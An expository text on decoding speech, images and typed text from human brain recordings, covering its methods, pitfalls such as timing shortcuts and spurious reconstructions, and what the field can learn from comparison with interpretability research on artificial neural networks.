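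In *Identifying Natural Images from Human Brain Activity*, Kendrick Kay and colleagues (2008) used brain scans to identify which photograph a person was viewing. They first scanned two people viewing 1,750 photographs and fitted a model for each voxel that predicted its response from the position, size and orientation of edges in a picture. They then scanned the same people viewing 120 new photographs and, for each scan, chose the photograph whose predicted response fitted best. When they averaged scans from many viewings of each photograph, they chose correctly 92% of the time for one person and 72% for the other, compared with less than 1% for guessing. With a single viewing, accuracy fell to 51% and 32%.

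Scores from tests with different numbers of candidates are hard to compare, but one can roughly convert between them if the match scores of right and wrong candidates follow bell curves of equal width.

| Correct when choosing between 2 | Correct when choosing among 100 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 8% |
| 91% | 28% |
| 96% | 50% |

A decoder that picks the correct item from two candidates 75% of the time would usually fail to pick it from a long list.

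### How an encoding-model decoder works

Kay and colleagues' models predict brain activity from content, so they are called encoding models. Such a model can decode a scan by predicting the activity for many candidates and keeping those whose predictions match the scan. Researchers can supply the candidates for pictures, but continuous speech has far too many possible texts, so a language model has to generate candidates during decoding.

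Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth built the best-known decoder of this kind in 2023. *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) and *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) describe its main steps.

1. Scan one person for many hours while they listen to stories, and note when each word occurs.
2. Convert each word into a list of numbers with a language model. In their copy of the decoder, Suvakovic and colleagues used the ninth layer of GPT-1, with five words of context.
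3. For every voxel, fit weights that predict its signal from these numbers. If $s(t)$ holds the numbers for the words around time $t$, the prediction is
$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_d w_{v,d} \cdot s(t-d)$$
The sum over several delays $d$ allows for the slow oxygen response. Fitting also penalises large weights, because neighbouring voxels behave alike and would otherwise give unstable results.
4. Keep the voxels that the weights predict best, usually 10,000 of them.
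5. Take a new scan. Let a language model propose likely next words for each candidate text so far, and predict the scan that each extended text would produce.
6. Compare the predictions with the real scan, keep the best candidates and return to step 5.

Suppose that only two voxels matter, that their measured responses are (0.8, 0.3), and that the text so far is "she wants to learn".

| Proposed continuation | Predicted responses | Squared distance from the scan |
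|---|---|---|
| to drive | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.02 |
| to park | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.05 |
| to cook | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.65 |

The decoder would keep the first two and drop the third. If noise lowered both measured responses by 0.2, "to park" would rank first, and "to cook" would still be far behind. Such a decoder therefore tends to identify the correct topic but choose the wrong words.

The language model also affects which text wins. By Bayes' rule,

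$$\log P(\text{text} \mid \text{scan}) = \log P(\text{scan} \mid \text{text}) + \log P(\text{text}) + \text{constant}$$

The encoding model supplies the first term on the right and the language model supplies the second. If the scan contains no information about the text, the first term is the same for every candidate, so the output is a text to which the language model assigns a high probability. That text will be as fluent as one decoded from an informative scan.

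### Stories, silent films and other people's brains

*Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, describes how researchers recorded the brain activity of three people as they listened to 16 hours of stories, and built a separate decoder for each person. On new stories, the decoders got some phrases right but more often captured only the gist. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet".

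By several measures, the output was much closer to the true story than chance would predict, but few of the exact words matched. In Suvakovic and colleagues' copy of the original decoder, about 18% of the decoded words matched words in the true passage. With 15,000 voxels and a newer language model to propose words, the match rate rose to about 20%. They quote 23 to 25% for the original study, which used a different test story.

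*Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) introduces *SemDecoder*, which outperformed the 2023 method in Chinese, English and French on all four measures used. The temporal lobes on both sides of the brain contributed strongly to decoding in each language.

More recording time also improves accuracy. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) finds that accuracy was still rising after 13.5 hours per person. Training one decoder on several people did not improve accuracy. Voxels in the same place in two brains can respond to different things, and in the 2023 study, a decoder trained on one person failed on another.

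Tang and Huth avoided this problem by converting one person's brain responses into another's. They had two people watch the same silent films and fitted a linear model that predicted the activity of each voxel in the first brain from the voxels in the second. They could then convert new scans from the second person and decode them with a decoder trained on the first. They tested this on three people, treating each in turn as the new person and the other two as references.

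On average, the decoded text was closer to the true story than expected by chance by 8.3 standard deviations with 70 minutes of shared films, 9.2 with 70 minutes of shared stories, and 15.3 with a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data. These figures are strong evidence that the text is related to the story, but they don't measure how much of the story's content the decoder recovered. The film result is more surprising because a converter fitted without any speech could still help decode speech.

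*Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) describes the full study that followed, which cut the new person's training from about 16 hours to about one. The researchers also simulated the brain damage typical of aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and could still decode the story. In their 2026 preprint, *Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke*, decoders produced word sequences that could describe what people with aphasia were hearing about, seeing or imagining.

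### Captions for remembered videos

Horikawa's decoder works in the opposite direction, predicting the features of a text from a brain scan. Six people each spent about 17 hours in the experiment and watched 2,180 short silent videos. Other people had written 20 captions for each video, and the language model DeBERTa turned the captions into numbers. Horikawa trained linear decoders, much like the probes in earlier sections, to predict these numbers from whole-brain activity.

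To turn the predicted numbers into a sentence, his program starts from a single meaningless token. It masks or inserts words, uses a second language model to fill the gaps, and keeps the versions whose DeBERTa numbers best match those decoded from the brain. It repeats these steps 100 times, and the text usually develops from fragments into a coherent description.

Horikawa compared the descriptions of viewed videos with the captions of 100 candidate videos and identified the right one about 50% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. By the rough conversion above, this corresponds to 96% in a two-way test, the score that Haxby and colleagues got with only eight categories. Horikawa averaged the scans from five viewings of each test video, but he also obtained understandable descriptions from single trials.

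He then had the participants close their eyes and recall the test videos. For the best-performing participants, the decoders picked the recalled video out of 100 nearly 40% of the time, although he had trained them only on scans of people watching videos. Accuracy varied considerably between people.

The word order in the descriptions also carried information. "A bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird" contain the same words, so a method that recovered only a list of objects could not distinguish them. Shuffling the words of a decoded description made it match the correct video less well, even when Horikawa shuffled only the nouns. However, he took the videos from the web and had no controlled set of unusual scenes, such as a man biting a dog. The decoder may have learned which relations are common instead of recovering each scene's relations from the scan.

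### Typed sentences and a timing shortcut

MEG is fast enough to follow individual key presses. Lévy and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had 35 volunteers read Spanish sentences word by word and then type them from memory without seeing the letters. Each recording contained less than an hour of typing. Their decoder, Brain2Qwerty, got 32% of characters wrong on average with MEG and 67% with EEG. The error rate for the best MEG participant was 19%.

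The MEG decoder seems to rely mainly on brain activity that controls the fingers. Its wrong guesses tended to be keys near the correct one, and its internal representations of letters separated left-hand keys from right-hand keys. Such a decoder can help people who are able to attempt finger movements, but its results are weak evidence that MEG can recover thoughts.

Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) present the second version in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. It used ten hours of typing from each of nine people and got 39% of words wrong on average. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports 22% for the best participant. The second version uses a trained network to detect key presses, whereas the first needed the time of each key press as input. Accuracy kept improving as the researchers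 added data.

Decoding words that people hear is harder, and part of the reported progress came from an error in the setup. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a network on brain recordings of 723 people reading or listening to five million words. The network received three seconds of signal from the start of each word and decoded all the words of a sentence together.

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, noticed that these windows overlap. If one word starts 0.3 seconds after another, the second window contains nearly the same signal as the first, shifted by 0.3 seconds. A network can use the shift to estimate roughly how long the first word lasted. "The" takes much less time to say than "understanding", so duration alone rules out many words. The researchers tested this on the 50 most common words in about 80 hours of recordings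 from one listener.

| Signal | How the network received the words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real MEG | together, with overlap | 22.3% |
| Synthetic signal unrelated to the speech | together, with overlap | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | together | 22.9% |
| Real MEG | one at a time | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signal unrelated to the speech | without overlap | 5.8% |

An artificial signal with no brain data did almost as well as the real recording, so timing could account for almost all of the gain from decoding words together. Without the overlap, the real recording still did better than the artificial one, which suggests that MEG contains some information about words.

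Jayalath and Parker Jones then decoded each word separately, combined several recordings of the same word and used a language model to choose among likely sentences. On 100 sentences useful to patients, built from 92 words, the error rate was 65.6% with one recording per word and 36.6% with five. The program also had the start time of each word and the number of words, which would not be available for spontaneous inner speech.

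### What a generative model can add

Image generators make it especially easy to overestimate a decoder, because they produce a realistic picture from almost any input. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined recent methods that decode features from a scan and pass them to a text-to-image model. Researchers had developed them on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large public collection of scans of people viewing photographs. The reconstructions got worse when Shirakawa and colleagues applied the methods to another dataset, whose test images came from categories absent from training.

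The photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset fall into a limited number of clusters, and the test images come from the same clusters as the training images. This matters because of how linear decoding works. Suppose that training uses scans $x_i$ with feature vectors $y_i$. The features that ridge regression, the usual method, predicts for a new scan $x$ can always be written as

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,y_i$$

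so every prediction is a weighted sum of the training features. Take a decoder trained only on beaches, with features (1, 0, 0), and kitchens, with features (0, 1, 0). If a person now looks at a large letter, with features (0, 0, 1), the third number of the prediction is still zero, even if the scan contains perfectly good information about the letter. The image generator then turns the result into a convincing beach or kitchen.

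Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. They argue that many photo-like reconstructions may be produced mostly by classifying brain activity into familiar categories and then inventing a picture. More varied training images reduced the problem, but text features alone could not specify what an image looked like.

Horikawa designed his method partly to avoid such inventions. When he trained his decoders on captions with shuffled words, the method produced relevant words in an incoherent order, so the language model that fills the gaps does not turn every output into a sensible sentence. This is good evidence against one kind of invention, but his linear decoders have the same limit as the one in the beach example and could still turn unfamiliar content into something familiar.

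A language decoder's accuracy can come almost entirely from its language model. Suvakovic and colleagues connected fMRI scans to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, and tested whether the system could pick the correct next word from 100 candidates. It succeeded 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing, but it still succeeded about 43% of the time when they replaced the scans with zeros. Guessing was the wrong baseline because the preceding text alone made some words far more likely than others.

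Content that a decoder adds can also be useful. One Brain2Qwerty participant meant to type "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" (the benefit outweighs the risks) and got ten letters wrong, but the decoder produced the intended sentence because its language model corrected them. This correction helps someone who wants to communicate, but it makes the output wrong for a researcher who wants to know exactly what the fingers did.

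### Reverse inference

People sometimes infer mental content from brain imaging without a trained decoder. They see activity in a brain region and conclude that the person scanned must be afraid, in love or using language, because earlier studies found activity there during those states. Russell Poldrack (2006) criticised this reasoning, called reverse inference, in *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?*.

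The problem is that most regions become active in many different tasks. If $L$ means that a person is using language and $A$ that a certain region is active, then

$$P(L \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(A \mid L)\,P(L) + P(A \mid \text{not } L)\,P(\text{not } L)}$$

Poldrack used the example of Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe long associated with language. In a database of published experiments, the area was active in about 19% of comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of those that didn't. If the probability of language is 50% beforehand, activity in Broca's area raises it to only 69%. If it is 10% beforehand, activity raises it to 20%, so the person is still probably doing something else.

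A trained decoder uses a pattern over thousands of voxels, and researchers can measure its error rate. But the measured accuracy holds only for the alternatives they tested. A classifier trained on faces and houses labels every scan as one or the other, even if the person is doing arithmetic.

It is also hard to infer a mental process from the brain region where decoding works. In the 2023 study, any one of three separate regions was enough to decode language better than chance by most measures. When Horikawa left out the brain's language network, he could still identify viewed videos almost 50% of the time. His result suggests that the network isn't necessary for decoding a visual scene, but it doesn't show what the network does when someone watches one.

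### Imagined content and unprompted thought

Most of these successes involve things that people saw or heard. Researchers know what was presented and when, and they can train decoders on thousands of examples and average repeated scans. They are less certain about imagined content, because people may imagine something different from what they were asked to, or at a different time.

Tests of imagination tend to use few alternatives or strong cues. In the 2023 study, participants imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify the story from the decoded text. Guessing would be right one time in five. This result shows that brain scans capture some of the meaning of an imagined story, but choosing among five known stories is much easier than writing down an unknown one.

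Horikawa's participants read a description of each video just before they recalled it. Because the fMRI signal is slow, activity from reading could have carried over into the recall scan. To check this, he applied the decoders to the period when they were reading and preparing. Accuracy was lower than during recall for all six participants and close to chance for most of them, so reading alone is unlikely to explain the results. However, the videos were familiar ones that he had chosen, and the participants had practised matching them to the descriptions.

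Training decoders on more than one kind of input may help them decode mental imagery. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* trained single decoders on both images and captions. These decoded mental imagery better than decoders trained on one kind of input, which suggests that they rely more on meaning that images and captions share.

Implanted electrodes make inner speech easier to record, but it is still hard to decode. *Imagined speech can be decoded from low- and cross-frequency intracranial EEG features*, which studied 13 patients with electrodes implanted for epilepsy, attributes the limited success so far to signals that are weaker and more variable than those of speech aloud. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* tested four people with electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. Using a set of seven words,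 the researchers could decode inner speech from some of the implants. They could also detect some aspects of inner speech that they hadn't asked for while participants counted or remembered a sequence, though they could roughly predict what the inner speech would be in these tasks.

Earlier studies have decoded individual objects from dreams, but Horikawa leaves full descriptions of dreams and mind wandering to future work. Researchers could check those descriptions only against the person's own report, which may be incomplete or wrong.

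### The need for a cooperative subject

The fMRI decoders also depend on the person's cooperation. Someone has to lie still in a large machine for an hour or more, and attend to the stories or films, before decoding can start. To test whether cooperation also matters during decoding, the 2023 team asked participants to resist while a story played, either by naming and imagining animals or by telling themselves a different story. The decoders could no longer reproduce the story they were hearing. The sound still reached their ears, so the decoders evidently depend on how a person attends to speech and not just on its presence.

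According to Airhart, people can use the same methods to resist the decoder that needs only an hour of training. But faster training removes some of the practical protection that came from requiring 16 hours in a scanner. Horikawa expects better alignment between brains to further reduce the data needed, and warns that decoding might reveal thoughts before a person has decided to express them.

Tang and Huth's converter uses responses to silent films to decode language, and they warn that people who consent to watching films may not realise that their scans can help researchers decode the stories they hear. Tang and Huth call for new rights and regulations to protect mental privacy.

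## How the opacity of networks compares with that of brains

Indirect measurement is one of several reasons brains are harder to study than artificial networks. The table compares a network whose weights are available with a person in an fMRI scanner.

| | Artificial network | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | every unit at every step | one pooled signal per voxel |
| Noise | almost none | noise from blood flow, movement and the scanner |
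| Resolution | single units, single steps | about a quarter of a million neurons, several seconds |
| Repetition | same input and starting state, same result | every repeat differs |
| Intervention | any unit, any value, any moment | rare and coarse in people |
| Wiring | every weight | partial maps without connection strengths |
| Training | the developer has the data and can retrain | a lifetime that nobody recorded |
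| Amount of data | as much as the computing budget allows | about 16 hours per person in large studies |
| Check on the content | input, output and, in designed tasks, the steps between | what the person saw or heard, and their own report |

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, describes many of these advantages. Olah points out that even a full map of a brain's connections would not show how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit, whereas an artificial network's weights show both.

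Researchers can isolate causes more easily in a network than in a brain because they can repeat a run exactly. They can save a hidden state, change one number in a copy and run both versions on the same input, so any later difference comes from that change. They can't do this with a brain because they can't return it to an earlier state. Laboratories can also share identical copies of a network, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it and can't pass it on.

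Repeated weights further reduce the work of understanding a network. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, applies the same weights all over a picture, and Olah counts only about 1,000 distinct units in its early layers, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. A recurrent network repeats its weights over time, so an update rule that researchers work out for one step holds at every step. The way the state represents something can still change between steps, as it did for grammatical number.

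Outside researchers have most of these advantages only if the developer releases the weights.

### What averaging hides

Suppose that 1,000 units respond to whether a sentence is about the past ($c = +1$) or the present ($c = -1$). Half of them rise for the past and fall for the present, and the other half do the opposite. The activity of unit $i$ is

$$a_i = s_i\,c + e_i$$

where $s_i$ is +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, and $e_i$ is noise. The average over all units and a probe with weights $s_i/1000$ then give

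$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_i a_i = 0 + \text{noise}, \qquad \frac{1}{1000}\sum_i s_i\,a_i = c + \text{noise}$$

Without noise, the average is zero for every sentence, but the probe separates past from present perfectly. Noise hardly changes this if it is independent between units. Even noise five times as large as the signal in every unit shrinks to $5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.16$ in the probe's reading, which therefore stays close to +1 or −1.

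A voxel's signal is roughly the average of its neurons' activity. The two halves would seldom balance exactly. With 510 units of one kind and 490 of the other, the average is $0.02\,c$. If the scanner adds noise of 0.5, one voxel is almost useless. But a classifier that combines 10,000 voxels, each with a bias of this size in either direction, reduces independent noise to 0.005, a quarter of the signal. Decoding then works, but only because the voxels happen to contain unequal numbers of the two kinds of neuron.

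Pooling can also hide content completely. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe a comparison of fMRI with recordings from single neurons in the parts of the macaque brain that respond to faces. In the anterior parts, single neurons strongly represented whose face the monkey was seeing, but researchers could not decode this from fMRI, although they could decode the direction the face was pointing.

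### A chip with every transistor visible

Olah told neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain either. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the talk, agrees on both points. However, easier access may not be enough to understand a system. The chip that Jonas and Kording studied is a good test of this because engineers know exactly how it works. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. A successful analysis should recover at least this outline.

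Besides removing transistors, Jonas and Kording recorded all of them while the simulated chip started up three games. They treated each change from off to on like a neuron firing and analyzed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | several apparent types | there is only one physical type, used in different circuits |
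| Relating single transistors to the picture | some closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel | the five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions | brain-like rhythms that differed by region | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region from another's past | registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | true, but in one game the method missed the effect in the other direction |
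| Reducing all activity to six patterns | some patterns followed the clock and the read-write signal | true, but this does not explain how the chip carries out an instruction |

The last result matters most for decoding. The researchers recovered real signals, including the clock, from the activity of the whole chip, but someone could decode the clock signal perfectly and still not know that the chip can add.

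Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that the article was controversial. One objection is that a brain isn't a microprocessor. Jonas and Kording agree that neurons are noisier, slower and more varied than transistors. They also agree that brain areas may be more specialised, which would make it more useful to study what single neurons respond to. But they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on a brain, which is far more complicated.

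Another objection is that the experiment was narrow. The chip only started games, which use many functions at once. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also say they could have searched for an adder if they had known such a thing existed.

The Economist's cover called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty", according to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017). The chip experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that complete recordings don't explain a system when researchers lack specific hypotheses and well-chosen tasks. The Sokoban researchers had both, but people designed the chip in separate modules, and training may not organise a network as neatly.

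### Signals in a dead salmon

Large recordings also create more opportunities for false discoveries. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested whether each voxel's signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods, using a threshold that noise alone would pass once in 1,000 tests. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

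If the tests had been independent, about eight voxels would have passed by chance:

$$8{,}064 \times 0.001 \approx 8, \qquad 1 - 0.999^{8{,}064} \approx 0.9997$$

The second number is the probability of at least one false result. Bennett and colleagues then applied two standard corrections for the number of tests. No voxels passed either one, even at much looser thresholds.

According to the journal version by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 26% of the relevant fMRI articles in NeuroImage in 2008 reported no such correction, although every major analysis program included one.

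Méloux and colleagues applied the same idea to networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They gave random weights to BERT, a transformer that reads text, and ran 300 film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activity correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The usual correction should remove the weak correlations, as it did for the salmon.

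The probe's success is a different problem. Unlike the salmon's brain, a random network does respond to its input, so a probe can find real information there, as it did in the untrained LSTM. To measure what training adds, Méloux and colleagues train the same probe on $B$ copies of the network with random weights and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

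A small $p$ means that random copies seldom do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies can be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Each of the three tests compared a trained network with 100 random copies. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third test predicted the coordinates of places from the activity of the language model Pythia-160m. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which random layers reduced to about 0.38. Trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors and, by the end of the network, clearly better than random layers.

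BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the first result. Its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, and averaging each review's word vectors may have discarded useful information. But the probe's score is not good evidence of what BERT learned. This kind of random control is much easier to construct for a network than for a brain, because nobody can scan a copy of a participant's brain with its connections set at random.

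### When several explanations fit

Even a complete recording can support several explanations. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two units, $A$ and $B$. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone could explain the output by $A$ alone, by $B$ alone or by both together.

| Test | Network's output | Prediction from $A$ alone | Prediction from $B$ alone | Prediction from both |
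|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, with $A$ set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, with $B$ set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary runs can't distinguish the three explanations. Preferring simpler explanations rules out the correct one and leaves the other two tied. Removing either unit changes nothing, because the other unit compensates. Only the last two tests identify the right explanation.

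To state this generally, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation $e$ as a simpler model that answers questions about a network. Its error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer of } e \text{ to } q)\big]$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the answers and the average runs over the chosen questions, which may include interventions. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. If some candidates answer every question exactly, adding questions can only reduce their number. In the example, the two interventions reduce it from three to one.

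The problem also appears to affect trained networks. Méloux and colleagues cite an exhaustive study of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Many remained even after the researchers required each one to reproduce the behaviour with no unnecessary parts. Interventions don't always help, because changing part of the activity can switch on a pathway that the network does not normally use.

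They also cite a proof that existing methods for matching a proposed algorithm to a network's activity can, in general, produce a match even for a random network. A flexible enough matching procedure can perform the algorithm's computation itself, just as a powerful probe can.

One reply is that a network runs one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can identify it. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may be true, but say researchers would still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Narrower claims are safer because setting one unit to zero on a fixed set of sentences has one definite effect. The finding that an LSTM needs unit 776 for plural subjects therefore doesn't depend on a unique explanation of the whole network. Claiming that the network stores the plural only in this unit would require more evidence.

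Neuroscience has the same problem and fewer ways to solve it. Research groups that analyzed the same brain scans to answer the same question have reached different conclusions, and they can't resolve the disagreement by setting particular neurons in the participants' brains to chosen values.

### What decoding shows about representation

Ritchie and colleagues argue that even if a decoder can tell from brain activity what someone saw, the activity may not represent it. They call the inference from decoding to representation the decoder's dictum. By their definition, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it and plays a role in the system because of that information. This is close to the earlier distinction between presence and use.

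They reconstruct the case for the dictum as follows.

1. Successful decoding shows that the activity carries information about the content.
2. If the brain represents the content there, other parts of the brain must be able to read it.
3. Neurons plausibly read a pattern by weighting and adding their inputs, much as a linear classifier does.
4. So if a linear classifier can read the content, the brain probably represents it in that form.

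The fourth step doesn't follow, because a classifier uses any difference that separates the training examples, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, researchers can decode the orientation of striped patterns from V1, where neurons represent orientation. But voxels are too coarse to show the columns of neurons that respond to each orientation, and nobody is sure what the classifier detects. It may combine small imbalances like those in the example of 510 and 490 units, or rely on larger irregularities in V1's map of the visual field or on responses to the edges of the pattern.

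Motion is an even clearer example of why higher decoding accuracy need not mean better representation. Area V5/MT+ is specialised for motion, and most of its neurons respond to direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet in one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, classifiers were right 86% of the time using activity from V1 and 65% using activity from V5/MT+.

A link to behaviour strengthens the evidence. In another experiment, researchers could decode the category of a shape from early visual cortex and from the lateral occipital cortex, a region that responds to objects. Decoding succeeded when people answered correctly and failed when they made mistakes only in the lateral occipital cortex, which suggests that people relied on the information in that region. Ritchie and colleagues still consider such results insufficient, because a region may carry information that merely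 correlates with what the brain uses.

Ritchie and colleagues prefer tests based on a model of how people make decisions. In one theory, people respond faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two answers. Two studies of brain recordings similarly found that responses were faster when the activity pattern was further from the classifier's boundary. This links the geometry of the activity to behaviour, but Ritchie and colleagues don't regard even this as proof of representation.

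The objection to the dictum applies equally to probes on hidden states, but with networks researchers can check the third and fourth steps directly. The weights show how later computations use each unit. If every weight from a unit to the other units and to the output is zero, the output can't depend on that unit, however accurately a probe can decode information from it. Most cases are less clear-cut and require an intervention.

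### Shared language and concepts without names

Researchers have a better idea of what to look for in a person's brain than in a network, even when they have complete access to the network. A neuroscientist and a participant speak the same language and have similar bodies, so the neuroscientist can guess that faces, places, hunger and pain are useful categories. The participant can also imagine a story when asked and say afterwards whether they managed it. Such reports may be wrong, but they are evidence that doesn't come from a brain scan.

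Language models share part of this background because they learn from human text. But a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. Méloux and colleagues cite several studies in which models' written explanations did not match the computation behind their answers.

A network may also track something people have no word for. Suppose that one direction in its state combines how formal a text is, how recently a number appeared and how deeply a line is indented. Separate probes for the three properties would each partly succeed, and a researcher might report three familiar concepts where the network uses a single unfamiliar one. Olah similarly points out that nobody knows all the functions a single unit might perform, so researchers can't list the possibilities and eliminate them one by one.

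Successfully decoding information from a brain or a network doesn't show that it uses the researcher's own system of description. A simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The two systems write six differently, as 110 and 6, but each form determines the other.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels chosen in advance, but a person still has to name the features they extract. Even in the Sokoban network, researchers could not label every channel.

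Brain decoding has nevertheless produced striking results. The LessWrong post *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* finds them surprisingly impressive, given how hard artificial networks have been to interpret. One explanation it offers is that larger or more robust networks tend to be more interpretable. The two fields also set different standards. An fMRI decoder can succeed by recovering the gist of a story, whereas researchers who study networks often also want to know which units carry the content and how the network computes it.
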